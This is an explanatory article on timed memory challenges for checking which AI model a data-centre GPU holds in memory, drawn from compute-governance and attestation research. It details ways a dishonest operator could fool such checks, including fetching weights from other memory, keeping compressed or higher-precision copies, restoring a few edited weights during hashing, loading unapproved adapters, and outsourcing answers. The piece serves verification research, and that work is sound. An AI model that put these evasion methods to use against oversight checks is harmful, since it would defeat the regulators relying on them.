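# Timed memory challenges: checking which AI model a chip holds by how fast it answers

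## Chip memory, model weights and the two parties to a check

A timed memory challenge tests what an AI chip holds in its own memory. An outsider sends an unpredictable question about the contents and accepts only a correct answer that arrives before a short deadline. In a typical case, a company that runs a data centre full of AI chips tells a regulator or a foreign government that the chips serve one approved model to the public and do nothing else. The company controls the software on the machines, so a log from that software is no more reliable than the company's own word. A status report from the chip itself can be trusted only as far as the people who designed the chip and those who have had physical access to it since. The outsider wants evidence that depends on neither the company's software nor the trustworthiness of those people.

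The two parties are called the prover and the verifier, which are standard terms from cryptography. The prover operates the chips and must show what they hold. The verifier sends the challenges, then times and checks the answers. The prover may be honest, but the verifier has to plan for one who keeps the approved model on a disk, runs something else on the chips, and fetches the approved model when a challenge arrives. Whether this can work depends on how big models are and how fast data can move between the places a machine can store it.

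### Model weights and their size

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and after that they normally stay fixed while people use it. To run the model, a chip turns the user's text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Two models with the same architecture differ only in their weights, so identifying the model a chip is running mostly means identifying the weights in its memory.

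The space they take is simple arithmetic:

size in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, needs 140 GB of memory for its weights at 16 bits per parameter, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000, 1,000 or 500 GB. Real 4-bit formats are a little larger because they also store scaling factors. Operators like smaller formats because they take less memory and can run faster. NVIDIA (2022) advertised that the 8-bit format on its H100 data-centre chip halves storage and doubles throughput compared with 16-bit formats. Rounding the weights to fewer bits produces different data, so a verifier has to define "the approved model" as one particular set of bytes in one particular format.

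### Why the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory

These AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), come packaged with fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or, by some writers, VRAM. The weights stay in this memory while the model runs because the model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to read through the weights again for each token.

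The H100's arithmetic units can process weights about 300 times faster than its memory can supply them. The chip can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Each weight needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic units could process about 1,000 trillion weights a second. NVIDIA specifies the HBM's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, which is 3.35 trillion weights at 8 bits each. Operators make up the difference by batching, which means processing tokens for hundreds of users together so that the chip uses each weight hundreds of times per read.

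Suppose the weights stayed in the server's ordinary memory and reached the chip at 64 GB/s through PCIe, the standard connection between a server and its add-on chips. The batch would have to exceed 15,000 tokens to keep the arithmetic units busy. An overnight bulk job might manage that, but it would be very hard for a live service, where people are waiting for replies. In its account of Rubin, its newest GPU, NVIDIA still describes text generation as fundamentally limited by the memory system.

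Some large models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only part of their weights for each token. This reduces the amount of data the chip has to read, but the part in use changes from token to token, so all the weights still have to be quickly accessible. The weights also share HBM with the key-value cache, which holds a running record of each conversation.

In *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) measured how much the location of data affects speed. They ran the same simple loop over a gigabyte of data on NVIDIA's GB200, a system that couples GPUs unusually tightly to a central processor. With the data in HBM, the loop ran at 3,963 GB/s. With the data in the processor's memory, it ran at 304 GB/s, thirteen times slower, even though the GB200 was designed to narrow this gap.

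On the GB200, programs can address the chip's memory and the processor's memory as one pool, so the software need not know where a piece of data physically is. The speed of access still depends on the data's location. In another test, the chip streamed through 256 MB of data at 14.1 GB/s when the data started on the processor's side and the system had to move it over on demand, compared with 4,606 GB/s when the system had moved it into HBM in advance. Keeping most of the data in HBM does not prevent a large slowdown. When Graddon and colleagues used a data set 25% larger than the GPU's memory, throughput fell to roughly a quarter of its former level.

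### Splitting a model into shards

Many models are too big for one chip. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so Llama 2 70B at 16 bits does not fit on it. Newer chips have more memory. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) gives 192 GB for NVIDIA's B200 and 288 GB for the B300, and Rubin also has 288 GB. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits still needs at least four Rubin chips, with 250 GB of weights on each.

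The part of the weights assigned to one chip is called a shard. Engineers can split a model in several ways, such as giving each chip a run of whole layers or, in a mixture-of-experts model, whole experts. Tensor parallelism, the most demanding method for the hardware, gives every chip a slice of every layer, and the chips combine their partial results at each step. This requires a very fast link between chips, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that tensor parallelism becomes extremely slow on servers that have to use PCIe instead.

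When a model is sharded, each chip can answer only for its own shard, so the verifier has to know how the operator divided the model and must challenge every chip involved. Sharding also means that AI chips come in large groups with fast links between them, and such a group has room for a lot besides the approved model. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 Rubin chips with a total of 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for twenty different trillion-parameter models at 8 bits.

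### The levels of memory

A computer stores data in a series of places, each generally larger and slower than the one before. The speed of each place depends on its latency, which is the delay before the first byte arrives, and its bandwidth, which is the number of bytes that arrive per second after that. The time to read one small item depends almost entirely on latency, while the time to read a model of many gigabytes depends mainly on bandwidth.

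The table uses the H100 because it has the most complete set of figures of any chip. The sizes and most of the speeds are NVIDIA's own figures for the chip and for the DGX H100, NVIDIA's eight-chip server. The network speed is 50 GB/s, converted from the 400 gigabits per second in NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. For the drives, *Micron 9650 SSD, the world's first PCIe® Gen6 SSD* (Toledo) gives 14 GB/s as the read speed of a drive of the H100's PCIe generation. The first three latencies are measurements from *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* (Manjunath and Ramachandra M, 2026). The other latencies are rules of thumb that give only the order of magnitude.

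| Where the data is | Size | Bandwidth to one chip | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip, in the L1 caches | about 33 MB in total | above HBM | 17 ns |
| On the chip, in the L2 cache | 50 MB | above HBM | 145 ns |
| The chip's own HBM | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 353 ns |
| HBM of the seven other chips in the server, over NVLink | 560 GB | 450 GB/s | about a microsecond |
| Host memory (the server's ordinary memory), over PCIe | 2 TB for eight chips | 64 GB/s | about a microsecond |
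| Solid-state drives in the server | 31 TB for eight chips | 14 GB/s per drive | tens of microseconds |
| Another machine, over the network | no fixed limit | 50 GB/s per network card | several microseconds |

The on-chip levels are the fastest, but they are tiny. All of an H100's caches together hold less than a thousandth of a large model's weights, so the chip has to keep reading from HBM. Manjunath and Ramachandra M also found that simple reads reach 91–94% of the 3,350 GB/s that NVIDIA advertises for HBM.

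Speeds drop sharply below HBM. A chip can read the memory of neighbouring chips over NVLink, which NVIDIA advertises at 900 GB/s for the H100, but that figure adds both directions together, so a chip can receive 450 GB/s. This is still seven times what it can receive through PCIe. *Harvest* (2026), a system that uses this difference, speeds up language models by storing data in the unused memory of nearby GPUs. It relies on the observation that GPUs in commercial service often have memory to spare. A dishonest prover could store a whole model the same way. Drives and network cards can work in parallel, so their combined speed can be well above the single-unit figures, but on this server everything they send to a chip must still pass through the chip's PCIe connection.

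Nearly every figure is larger on Rubin. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of HBM at 19.2 TB/s per chip, 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, and up to 1.5 TB of host memory for each pair of chips. But the memory levels have not all sped up equally, which matters more for a timing check. According to NVIDIA, host memory on this platform can deliver up to 1.2 TB/s, and it reaches the GPUs over a dedicated link instead of PCIe. HBM is about 52 times faster than the path from host memory on the H100, but the ratio may be as low as 16 on Rubin. The smaller gap benefits customers but makes it harder for a verifier to rely on timing.

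### Hashes, nonces and commitments

Almost every version of the check uses three tools from cryptography. The first is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the data changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same string. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint for a file of any size, including a file of model weights.

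A nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier puts into each challenge. If the prover has to hash the weights together with the nonce, it cannot reuse an old answer or compute the new one before the challenge arrives.

To make a cryptographic commitment, the prover publishes a hash of the weights combined with a secret random string. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the prover can't later claim to have committed to different ones. In the regulator's case, the company could commit to its model on the day of approval, and every later check could refer to that commitment.

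None of these tools shows where the data is. A company that stores its approved weights on a disk in another building can still load them, hash them with the nonce and send back a correct answer. Doing so takes longer, and the deadline is meant to catch that delay.

### Why rivals may not trust the chip's own report

A more direct approach is to have the chip report what it is running. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key built into the hardware to sign a statement about the software it has started, and anyone with the manufacturer's matching public key can check the signature. NVIDIA supports this on the H100 as part of Confidential Computing, a feature that shields a customer's work from whoever owns the server. A bank that rents chips from a cloud company and trusts NVIDIA may need no assurance beyond attestation.

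If one country's firm designed the chip and a rival country holds it, the rival has reason to worry about hidden functions in it. The first country has to worry that the rival, with a laboratory and plenty of time, could extract the signing key and then sign whatever it likes. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compared six approaches to checking compliance. They judged that security features inside the chip give the clearest view of what it is doing, but they also listed "severe security challenges", including untrusted suppliers, and warned that insecure chips may need replacing.

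Simpler readings from the chip are weaker still. The H100 already counts its own operations, memory accesses and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these counters exist for debugging and that firmware, the low-level software on the chip, can access them. He considers them weaker against an adversary than the other metering designs he reviews, but good enough for near-term domestic regulation, where operators cooperate.

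## What a timed memory challenge is and what passing it shows

The prover passes a timed memory challenge only if its answer is correct and on time. The verifier is testing for residency, meaning that the data is in the chip's own fast memory when the challenge arrives, not stored elsewhere, such as on a disk. The test can cover a whole model, a single shard, or a reserved block, which is a region of memory that the parties set aside beforehand and fill with data the verifier chose, usually random numbers.

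### One round of the check

Before the first challenge, the prover commits to the data. The commitment has to fix every detail that affects an answer, including the number format, the byte order and which chip holds which shard. Otherwise a prover who gives a wrong answer can blame it on a misunderstanding about the layout.

The verifier waits for a random length of time, generates a nonce, starts a clock and sends the nonce to the chip. In some designs, the nonce selects random positions in the data, and the chip returns the bytes at those positions. In others, the nonce is the key for a keyed hash, whose result depends on both the key and the data, and the chip returns the hash. When the answer arrives, the verifier stops the clock and checks whether the answer met the deadline and matches the correct one.

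Checking random positions requires little reading, since three hundred 4 KB blocks total only 1.2 MB. A keyed hash over a whole shard detects a change to a single bit, but the chip has to read the whole shard to compute it. For a 70 GB shard on an H100, the reading alone takes at least 21 milliseconds at the full speed of HBM.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built a complete challenge round for GPUs. They first place a block of random data in the GPU's memory. The verifier then sends a batch of fresh nonces at a random moment, which in their experiments came at most two minutes after the previous challenge. For each nonce, the GPU runs Argon2id, a hash function designed to use a lot of memory, and mixes the stored data into every step. It then uses SHA-256 to hash all the results into one short string, which it sends back.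 The GPU can carry on with other work in the meantime, which operators will like but which also limits what a pass can show.

### How the verifier knows the right answer

In the simplest method, the verifier keeps its own copy of the data and uses it to work out the expected answer to any challenge. It can do this before sending the challenge or long after receiving the reply, because only the prover has to meet the deadline. If the model is openly published, the verifier needs only enough storage to hold it. The method is usually impractical for a secret model, because the weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets and the company would be especially unwilling to give them to a rival government.

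A Merkle tree lets the verifier check the data without keeping a copy. The prover splits the data into blocks and hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. To prove that a block belongs to the data, the prover sends the block with the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, and the verifier recomputes the root from them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers in secure hardware, uses such a tree to commit to 140 GB of weights in 32 bytes. Its version groups hashes 128 at a time and adds about 0.8% to the storage. But Tinfoil's software checks each block as the server reads it from disk, and stops checking once the weights are in GPU memory. A memory challenge would have to check the blocks held in GPU memory in a similar way.

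Dividing 140 GB into 4 KB blocks gives about 34 million blocks. In a tree built from pairs, the proof for one block takes 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, so an answer covering 300 blocks and their proofs is about 1.5 MB. Only the blocks need to arrive before the deadline. The hashes can follow later because the root already fixes what the blocks must be.

The drawback is that the verifier sees those blocks. At 300 blocks a minute, it would receive as many bytes in 79 days as the whole model contains. Some blocks would repeat, so it would hold about 63% of the weights. A prover could avoid this by returning only a keyed hash before the deadline and revealing the blocks behind it later, somewhere the verifier cannot copy them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking agreements between rival states, proposes such an arrangement, in which the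 verifier receives only hashes and the prover later opens a random selection of them inside a sealed checking facility on the prover's premises. The facility reports whether the data matched, and the data never leaves the building.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues describe a cryptographic alternative in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*. Each block of a stored file has a mathematical tag. The server combines the blocks and tags selected by a challenge into one short proof, which the client can check without having the blocks. The challenge and response are each slightly more than a kilobit. The scheme was designed for archives, where nobody needs an answer within milliseconds, and its arithmetic on very large numbers would slow an honest chip's answer.

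A reserved block contains no secret, so the verifier can keep the random numbers it sent. It can also have the chip generate them from a short seed, provided that the generation is slow. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey describes a design in which the verifier computes in advance only the values it will ask about, so it never has to hold the full contents.

Whichever method the parties use, someone must establish that the committed data is the approved model. Anyone can check this for a public model by downloading it and recomputing its root. For a private model, as Tinfoil acknowledges, outsiders can tell from the root only that they are getting the same model every time. If a regulator tested the model before approving it, the regulator must make sure the root was computed from the weights it tested.

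### The argument from a correct answer to residency

The reasoning works by elimination. Each premise rules out one place, other than the chip's memory, that a correct answer could have come from.

1. The answer depends on the data.
2. The prover cannot predict the challenge.
3. The prover cannot recompute the data in time, or unpack it from something smaller.
4. The prover cannot fetch the data in time from anywhere else.
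5. Nobody else can answer in time on the chip's behalf.

Therefore the data was resident in the chip's memory when the challenge arrived.

Whether a chip needs the data to answer can depend on the order in which it feeds its inputs into a hash function. In *Careful with Composition*, Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton examine a storage check in which the server hashes the file followed by the nonce. Common hash functions read their input from front to back and keep only a short summary of what they have read. A dishonest server can therefore hash the file once, save the summary, delete the file, and still pass every challenge by finishing the calculation when the nonce arrives. If the nonce comes first, the server has to go through the whole file again for each challenge. The mistake is easy to make because a standard style of security proof appeared to guarantee that the file-first version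 was safe.

For the challenge to be unpredictable, the nonce must come from a random number generator that the prover can neither influence nor read, and it must be too long for the prover to store an answer for every possible value. The positions must range over all the data, or the prover will keep only the parts that are checked. The timing must also be unpredictable, because a prover who knows that challenges come on the hour can load the approved model five minutes before.

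Whether the premise about recomputing and unpacking holds depends on the data. It holds for random numbers because no method can store them in less space. If the prover generated them from a seed, regenerating them must also take longer than the deadline allows. The premise fails for model weights. Most models use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which 8 bits, the exponent, record how large the number is. Weights tend to be similar in size, so a few exponents recur often. *ZipServ* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the 8 exponent bits carry only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information, so software could in theory shrink BF16 weights by a factor of about 1.5 and still restore every bit.

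A verifier can no longer count on unpacking being slow. Fan and colleagues built software that keeps the weights compressed by up to 30% in GPU memory and unpacks them just as the arithmetic units use them. It runs models 1.22 times as fast on average as vLLM, a widely used program for serving them, because the chip has less data to read. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the weights into small tiles that the GPU can unpack separately. A chip that holds such a copy can go straight to any position a verifier names.

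For weights, then, a pass shows only that the chip held either the data or enough information to rebuild it before the deadline. The verifier can largely fix this weakness by having the prover commit to the compressed file instead of the original. Tan and colleagues come within 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight of the theoretical minimum for this kind of compression, so a prover could shrink the file very little further.

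A timed challenge can rule out a fetch from elsewhere only if the chip's memory is clearly faster than every other place the data could be, and the deadline falls inside that gap. The size of the gap depends on the chip, how much data the challenge covers, and where the verifier's clock is. Reading a small item from a neighbouring chip takes only about a microsecond, and a verifier on the far side of a network may see random delays longer than that. The working draft therefore uses response-time domains, which are sets of memory locations whose response times are too close together for the verifier's equipment to tell apart. A pass shows that the data was somewhere in the domain. The draft's author knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on a network can tell one server's memory from the next server's.

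Another machine could also compute the answer and pass it along. An operator serving a popular model keeps many identical copies of it, so one chip that holds the model could answer small challenges for dozens that don't. A verifier can make this harder by challenging all the chips at once with questions that take substantial computation, or by filling a reserved block on each chip with different random data, so that a helper needs enough memory to store the block of every chip it answers for. Monfared and colleagues add a test based on rounding errors, which differ between types of GPU. The test can reveal that a different type of GPU did the work, but it can't distinguish two GPUs of the same type, and they don't try to prevent outsourcing to an identical GPU.

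### How many positions to ask about

When a challenge uses random positions, a prover who is missing a little of the data may get lucky. Let f be the share of the data that the prover cannot produce in time. Each random position has a chance of 1 − f of falling on data the prover does have, so all k positions do so with a probability of (1 − f)^k. The probability that at least one of them exposes the gap is

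P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the data is missing and the verifier asks about 300 positions, it detects the loss with probability P = 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Ateniese and colleagues give a similar example, in which checking 460 blocks detects a 1% loss with a probability above 99%. If the verifier never asks about the same position twice in a challenge, the probability is slightly higher than the formula gives.

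The formula does not depend on the size of the data, so checking 300 positions is as effective for a trillion-parameter model as for a small one. This makes spot checks practical. But 1% of a larger model is more memory. For a 140 GB model it is 1.4 GB, enough to hold Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with 873 million parameters that takes up 0.9 GB at 8 bits.

The verifier has to check more positions when less data is missing. With 0.1% missing, checking 300 positions exposes the prover only 26% of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. It can spread these over ten challenges if the same data stays missing throughout. The formula also assumes that the prover cannot guess the missing data. A single weight has so few likely values that a guess sometimes succeeds, so asking for whole blocks is safer.

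### Data present, or no room left

Everything so far concerns whether the chip holds certain data, but a verifier often also wants to confirm that it has no room for anything more. The working draft separates these two uses, and confusing them is probably the easiest way to conclude too much from a pass.

An approved Llama 2 70B at 4 bits occupies 35 GB, so a single H100 with 80 GB of memory can hold it and a second model of the same size, with 10 GB to spare. The chip can answer every challenge about the approved model correctly and on time, because that model really is in memory. More challenges about the approved weights will never reveal the second model.

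To show that no room is left, the verifier has to know the chip's true capacity and ask about data that fills it completely. In practice, the verifier fills the remaining space with random numbers and challenges those too, which cryptographers call a proof of secure erasure. The data also has to be incompressible. Suppose Llama 2 70B at 16 bits takes up 140 GB across two H100s and random numbers fill the other 20 GB. If the prover compresses the weights by 30%, it frees 42 GB, enough for a second 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which needs 35 GB. The verifier therefore has to count weights at their compressed size rather than their size on disk. Carefully made low-precision formats can't be compressed as much. Tan and colleagues found that two common formats, SmoothQuant and AWQ, use only 1.1 to 1.3 times the theoretical minimum.

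The memory of a chip serving users can never be completely full, since the chip needs space for its programs and the key-value cache. *notes on software based compute usage verification* also raises the possibility that a prover could compute inside memory that is already full, by altering the contents reversibly and restoring them before the next challenge. Theorists call this catalytic computation. The note's guess is that it would not help a cheat much.

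### Copies that are almost right

A lower-precision copy normally fails because rounding, say from 16-bit weights to 4-bit, discards information the prover needs to return the original bytes. But a higher-precision copy can pass if the approved model was made from it by a fixed rounding procedure. For example, if the approved model is an 8-bit version, a prover can keep the 16-bit original in memory, round the requested weights when challenged, and answer correctly while running an unapproved model.

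Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, changes more weights with some methods than with others. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example answers leaves only about 5–15% of the weights unchanged. Checking two or three random positions would be enough to detect such a copy. Reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own attempts, changes far fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, shares 86% of its weights with its base model. With 14% of the weights different, checking 20 single-weight positions still detects the substitution 95% of the time.

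Much smaller edits can still change what a model does. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights directly. Changing 1,023 of them raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 8.35% to 37.80%. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) changed 140 weights and raised the same model's score on that test from 15.4% to 39.0%, under different conditions. According to Syed's analysis, the unedited model tends to repeat itself until it reaches its length limit, and the edit mostly gets it to finish, without adding much reasoning ability. Even so, a regulator who approved a model based on its test results could not assume that those results hold for a copy with 140 weights changed.

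Spot checks rarely catch edits this small. If the verifier asks about 300 individual weights, its chance of hitting one of the 1,023 is about 1 in 2,800. Asking for 4 KB blocks helps, because each block covers 2,048 weights at 16 bits, but the chance of catching the 140-weight edit is still at most 9%. Ateniese and colleagues deal with small losses in archives by storing redundant data so the owner can repair the file. That doesn't help a verifier here, because the prover has the original weights and changed them on purpose.

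A prover can compute the correct keyed hash of the whole model despite the 1,023 edited weights, even though a single changed bit alters the hash. It can keep the original values in a table, which takes about 6 KB including their positions, and use them in place of the edited ones during the computation. *SAGE* (2022), a method for checking software on GPUs, describes this trick as an attack on its own checksum, in which the attacker keeps a correct copy of whatever it altered and redirects reads to that copy. SAGE's checksum reads memory in a scrambled order, which is meant to make the redirection slow enough to notice. With so few edited weights, the prover can avoid redirection by writing the original values back when the challenge arrives, computing the hash, and then putting the edits in again.

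The check correctly shows that all the approved data was in the chip's memory, but the memory also held a few kilobytes that turn that data into a different model. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that operators add to a model instead of changing it, can have the same effect. A prover who loads an unapproved adapter next to an untouched approved model passes any challenge that covers only the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) points out that the base model and the adapter each need checking.

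To keep both versions, a prover needs extra memory roughly equal to the size of the difference between them. That is nearly a second model's worth for a supervised fine-tune, and about 14% of the original's size, plus an index, for the reinforcement-learning case. A verifier can rule out both by showing that the chip has too little free memory, but this cannot rule out a 6 KB table, because every chip in service has at least that much free.

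### In memory but not in use

A chip can hold the approved model in memory while computing something else. The challenge concerns the contents of memory, and none of the five premises is about what the arithmetic units are doing. The round that Monfared and colleagues designed allows other work to run during the check, so a chip can pass while running a second job, as long as that job fits in the remaining memory and does not delay the answer past the deadline.

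Passing a timed memory challenge shows that the weights are in the chip's memory when the challenge arrives. It doesn't show what the chip held ten minutes earlier, or which weights it used for a particular customer's request. How much a verifier can infer about these depends on how often the challenges come. Spoczynski and Melara describe a familiar security weakness of this kind, in which a system checks data at one moment and uses it at another, and an attacker makes a change in between.

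A prover can break the rules even on a chip that runs only the approved model, by secretly using that model for a forbidden purpose. The chip then has exactly the right weights in memory. The working draft describes this as the hardest violation to detect, so its design relies mainly on recording the traffic in and out of the machines and recomputing a random sample of the work, with memory challenges as an optional addition.

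## Earlier timed checks and related kinds of proof

Cryptographers tested remote machines with unpredictable questions long before anyone needed to know which AI model a chip holds. Several of their methods closely resemble a timed memory challenge but support different conclusions.

| Check | What a pass shows | Role of time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed memory challenge | Certain data was in the chip's own memory | Rules out fetching the data | No other source can answer in time |
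| Proof of retrievability | The prover can return a whole file | Almost none | The owner encoded the file beforehand |
| Proof of space | The prover has set aside a certain amount of storage | Rules out recomputing the stored data | The data is slow to regenerate |
| Memory-hard function | Someone used a lot of memory for one calculation | Grows if the prover uses less memory | No shortcut exists |
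| Proof of work | Someone did a certain amount of computing | None, unless the verifier adds a deadline | No shortcut exists |
| Enclave attestation | A genuine chip started certain software | None | The maker is honest and its keys are secret |

### Proofs of storage, memory and effort

A proof of retrievability lets a storage company's customers check that their files can be recovered. It adds an error-correcting code to the kind of spot check that Ateniese and colleagues designed for archives. The code spreads redundant data through the file, so the customer can rebuild all of it from any large enough part. A server that keeps passing the spot checks must hold at least that much. The server may take minutes to answer and may keep the file on tape, so passing is no evidence of residency.

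In a proof of space, the prover fills storage with data whose only purpose is to take up room. Each value depends on earlier ones, so a prover who deleted the data would have to redo a long calculation to answer a question about it. *PoSME* (Condrey, 2026) explains that if each block could be computed directly from a short seed, a cheating prover could produce blocks on demand instead of storing them. A disk is usually fast enough to pass, so passing doesn't show that the data is in a chip's fast memory.

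Memory-hard functions, such as the Argon2id that Monfared and colleagues use in their challenge round, are slow or take much more computation when run with too little memory. They were developed to hinder attackers who guess passwords on cheap custom chips. The memory only has to be available during the calculation, so a prover can clear some space when the challenge arrives and reload its own data afterwards. The function also has to suit the chip. Condrey's function spends most of its time waiting for single reads from memory, and GPUs ran it 14 to 19 times slower than a consumer processor. If a verifier sent that function to a GPU as a challenge, the prover could get the answer sooner from the ordinary processor beside it.

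Proof of work is the puzzle behind Bitcoin. The prover searches for an input x whose hash H(x) falls below a target. If each try succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p tries on average, while the verifier needs only one hash to check the result. The solution doesn't show which machine did the search or what else was in that machine's memory.

### Attestation by an enclave

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates so that other software, including the operating system, cannot read or alter what runs there. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an NVIDIA GPU derives the key that signs its attestation report from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of five certificates that leads back to NVIDIA.

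Attestation works at any distance and needs no deadline. But its measurements describe the software the machine loaded at launch, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. They cover the model's weights only if that software checks the weights, as Tinfoil's does.

The harder problem is whether the keys can be trusted. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA does not design its confidential-computing feature to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have broken the feature at low cost. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* goes further and assumes that rival states will not trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

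### Timing a checksum on small devices

Timed memory challenges descend most directly from software attestation, which uses no secret keys. One of the first examples was SWATT (2004), a check for small embedded devices. The verifier sends a random seed, and the device uses it to read its memory in a scrambled order, updating a checksum with each value. Malware that redirects reads to a saved copy can't predict which reads will hit the part it altered, so it has to check every address first. Over many reads, those extra instructions add up to a delay the verifier can measure. SWATT covers the device's entire memory, which takes too long on a machine with a large memory.

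*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) brought the method to an ordinary PC by checking much less. The program computes a checksum of only its own code. Once the verifier knows that this code is intact and running, the code can hash any other software the verifier wants to check.

The least costly attack they identified added only 0.6 processor cycles to each pass through the checksum loop, so the loop had to run long enough for the delay to show. If a is the most time an attacker could save elsewhere, c the processor's clock speed and o the attacker's extra cycles per pass, the number of passes n must satisfy

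n > c × a ÷ o

The attacker could save at most about 0.25 ms, nearly all of it by shortening the network delay. At 2.8 GHz, the check needs roughly 1.2 million passes for the attack's slowdown to match that saving. Seshadri and colleagues used 2.5 million, which took just under 50 ms and made the attack about half a millisecond slower than an honest run. They tested the check for two hours at each of two places on a local network and caught every tampered run. At one of the places, they also had 5 false alarms in 60 checks because they had misjudged the network delay.

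Jakobsson and Johansson, in *Retroactive Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms*, focused on the space code needs rather than the code itself. Their method, memory-printing, is close to what cryptographers now call a proof of secure erasure. A phone moves the contents of its working memory to flash storage and fills the free space with pseudo-random data. It then changes that data repeatedly in a scattered order and computes a keyed hash of everything. Malware that stays in working memory displaces some of the data, which must then be kept in slower storage.

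The Android G1, a 2008 phone with 128 MB to check, took 20 nanoseconds to read a four-byte item from working memory and about a microsecond to read one from flash. Writing to flash could take another 2 milliseconds if the phone had to erase a block first. The verifier kept sending new seeds to stop an outside computer from helping, because forwarding a seed over Wi-Fi and getting a result back took at least 14 milliseconds, which was long enough for the verifier to notice. The whole check took about a minute.

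A timed memory challenge uses the same reasoning, treating a GPU's HBM as the fast memory and everything outside the chip as the slow storage.

### Criticism of exact timing

Other researchers soon questioned how much these timings could prove. According to Jakobsson and Johansson, Castelluccia and colleagues found vulnerabilities in SWATT, though some of those findings are disputed. *AsiaCCS Attestation Tutorial v7* lists the general weaknesses. The verifier has to know the exact hardware, because a slightly faster processor could hide the attacker's extra work. It is hard to prove that the checksum code is as fast as possible, and a faster version would give an attacker time to spare. The device must have no contact with a helper during the check. The verifier also needs a direct connection to the device, since delays on a longer route could exceed the delay it is trying to detect.

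Pioneer had all of these limits, and Seshadri and colleagues acknowledged them. They called proving their code optimal an open problem, and found places where they could insert an instruction that does nothing without slowing the program down. In *Assured Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms*, Jakobsson and Johansson (2010) described a version of memory-printing as the first software attestation with provable security. But their argument assumes that the code is nearly optimal, which is the hardest part to prove.

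One response was to stop relying on exact timing. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) designed SMART, which adds a small amount of trusted hardware to a cheap device. The checking code sits in read-only memory, has its own protected key and cannot be interrupted. However, this design again requires trusting whoever made the hardware.

Another was to find a checksum with a provable minimum running time. Gligor and Woo (2019) treat the words in memory, v₀ to v_d, as the coefficients of a polynomial:

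H(v) = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) × xⁱ mod p

Here p is a prime, x is a random number, and the values sᵢ, derived from k further random numbers, scramble the memory words through the bitwise operation ⊕. Gligor and Woo proved that, in a detailed model of a processor, any program that gets the right answer needs at least k + 22 words of memory and (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles. A cheat has at most a 3/p chance of beating this bound. With k = 4, the minimum is 120 cycles per word checked.

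*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) uses this polynomial on an ordinary ARM processor. The system checks 192 KB of fast on-chip memory in about 10 seconds, making 500 passes so that even one malicious instruction causes a measurable delay. A small controller wired directly to the device times the check, to avoid the variable delays of a network. An H100 has more than 400,000 times as much memory to check.

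A timed memory challenge can work without a provably optimal program if it is designed to detect a larger delay. Tampering slowed Pioneer by about 1%, while the H100 reads its HBM about 52 times faster than it can receive data from host memory. However, a check built around large transfers will miss the kind of tiny change that Pioneer was designed to detect.

### SAGE on the A100

In *SAGE* (USENIX Annual Technical Conference, 2023), Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues brought software attestation to NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU and the predecessor of the H100. They knew of no earlier attempt that had succeeded on a GPU.

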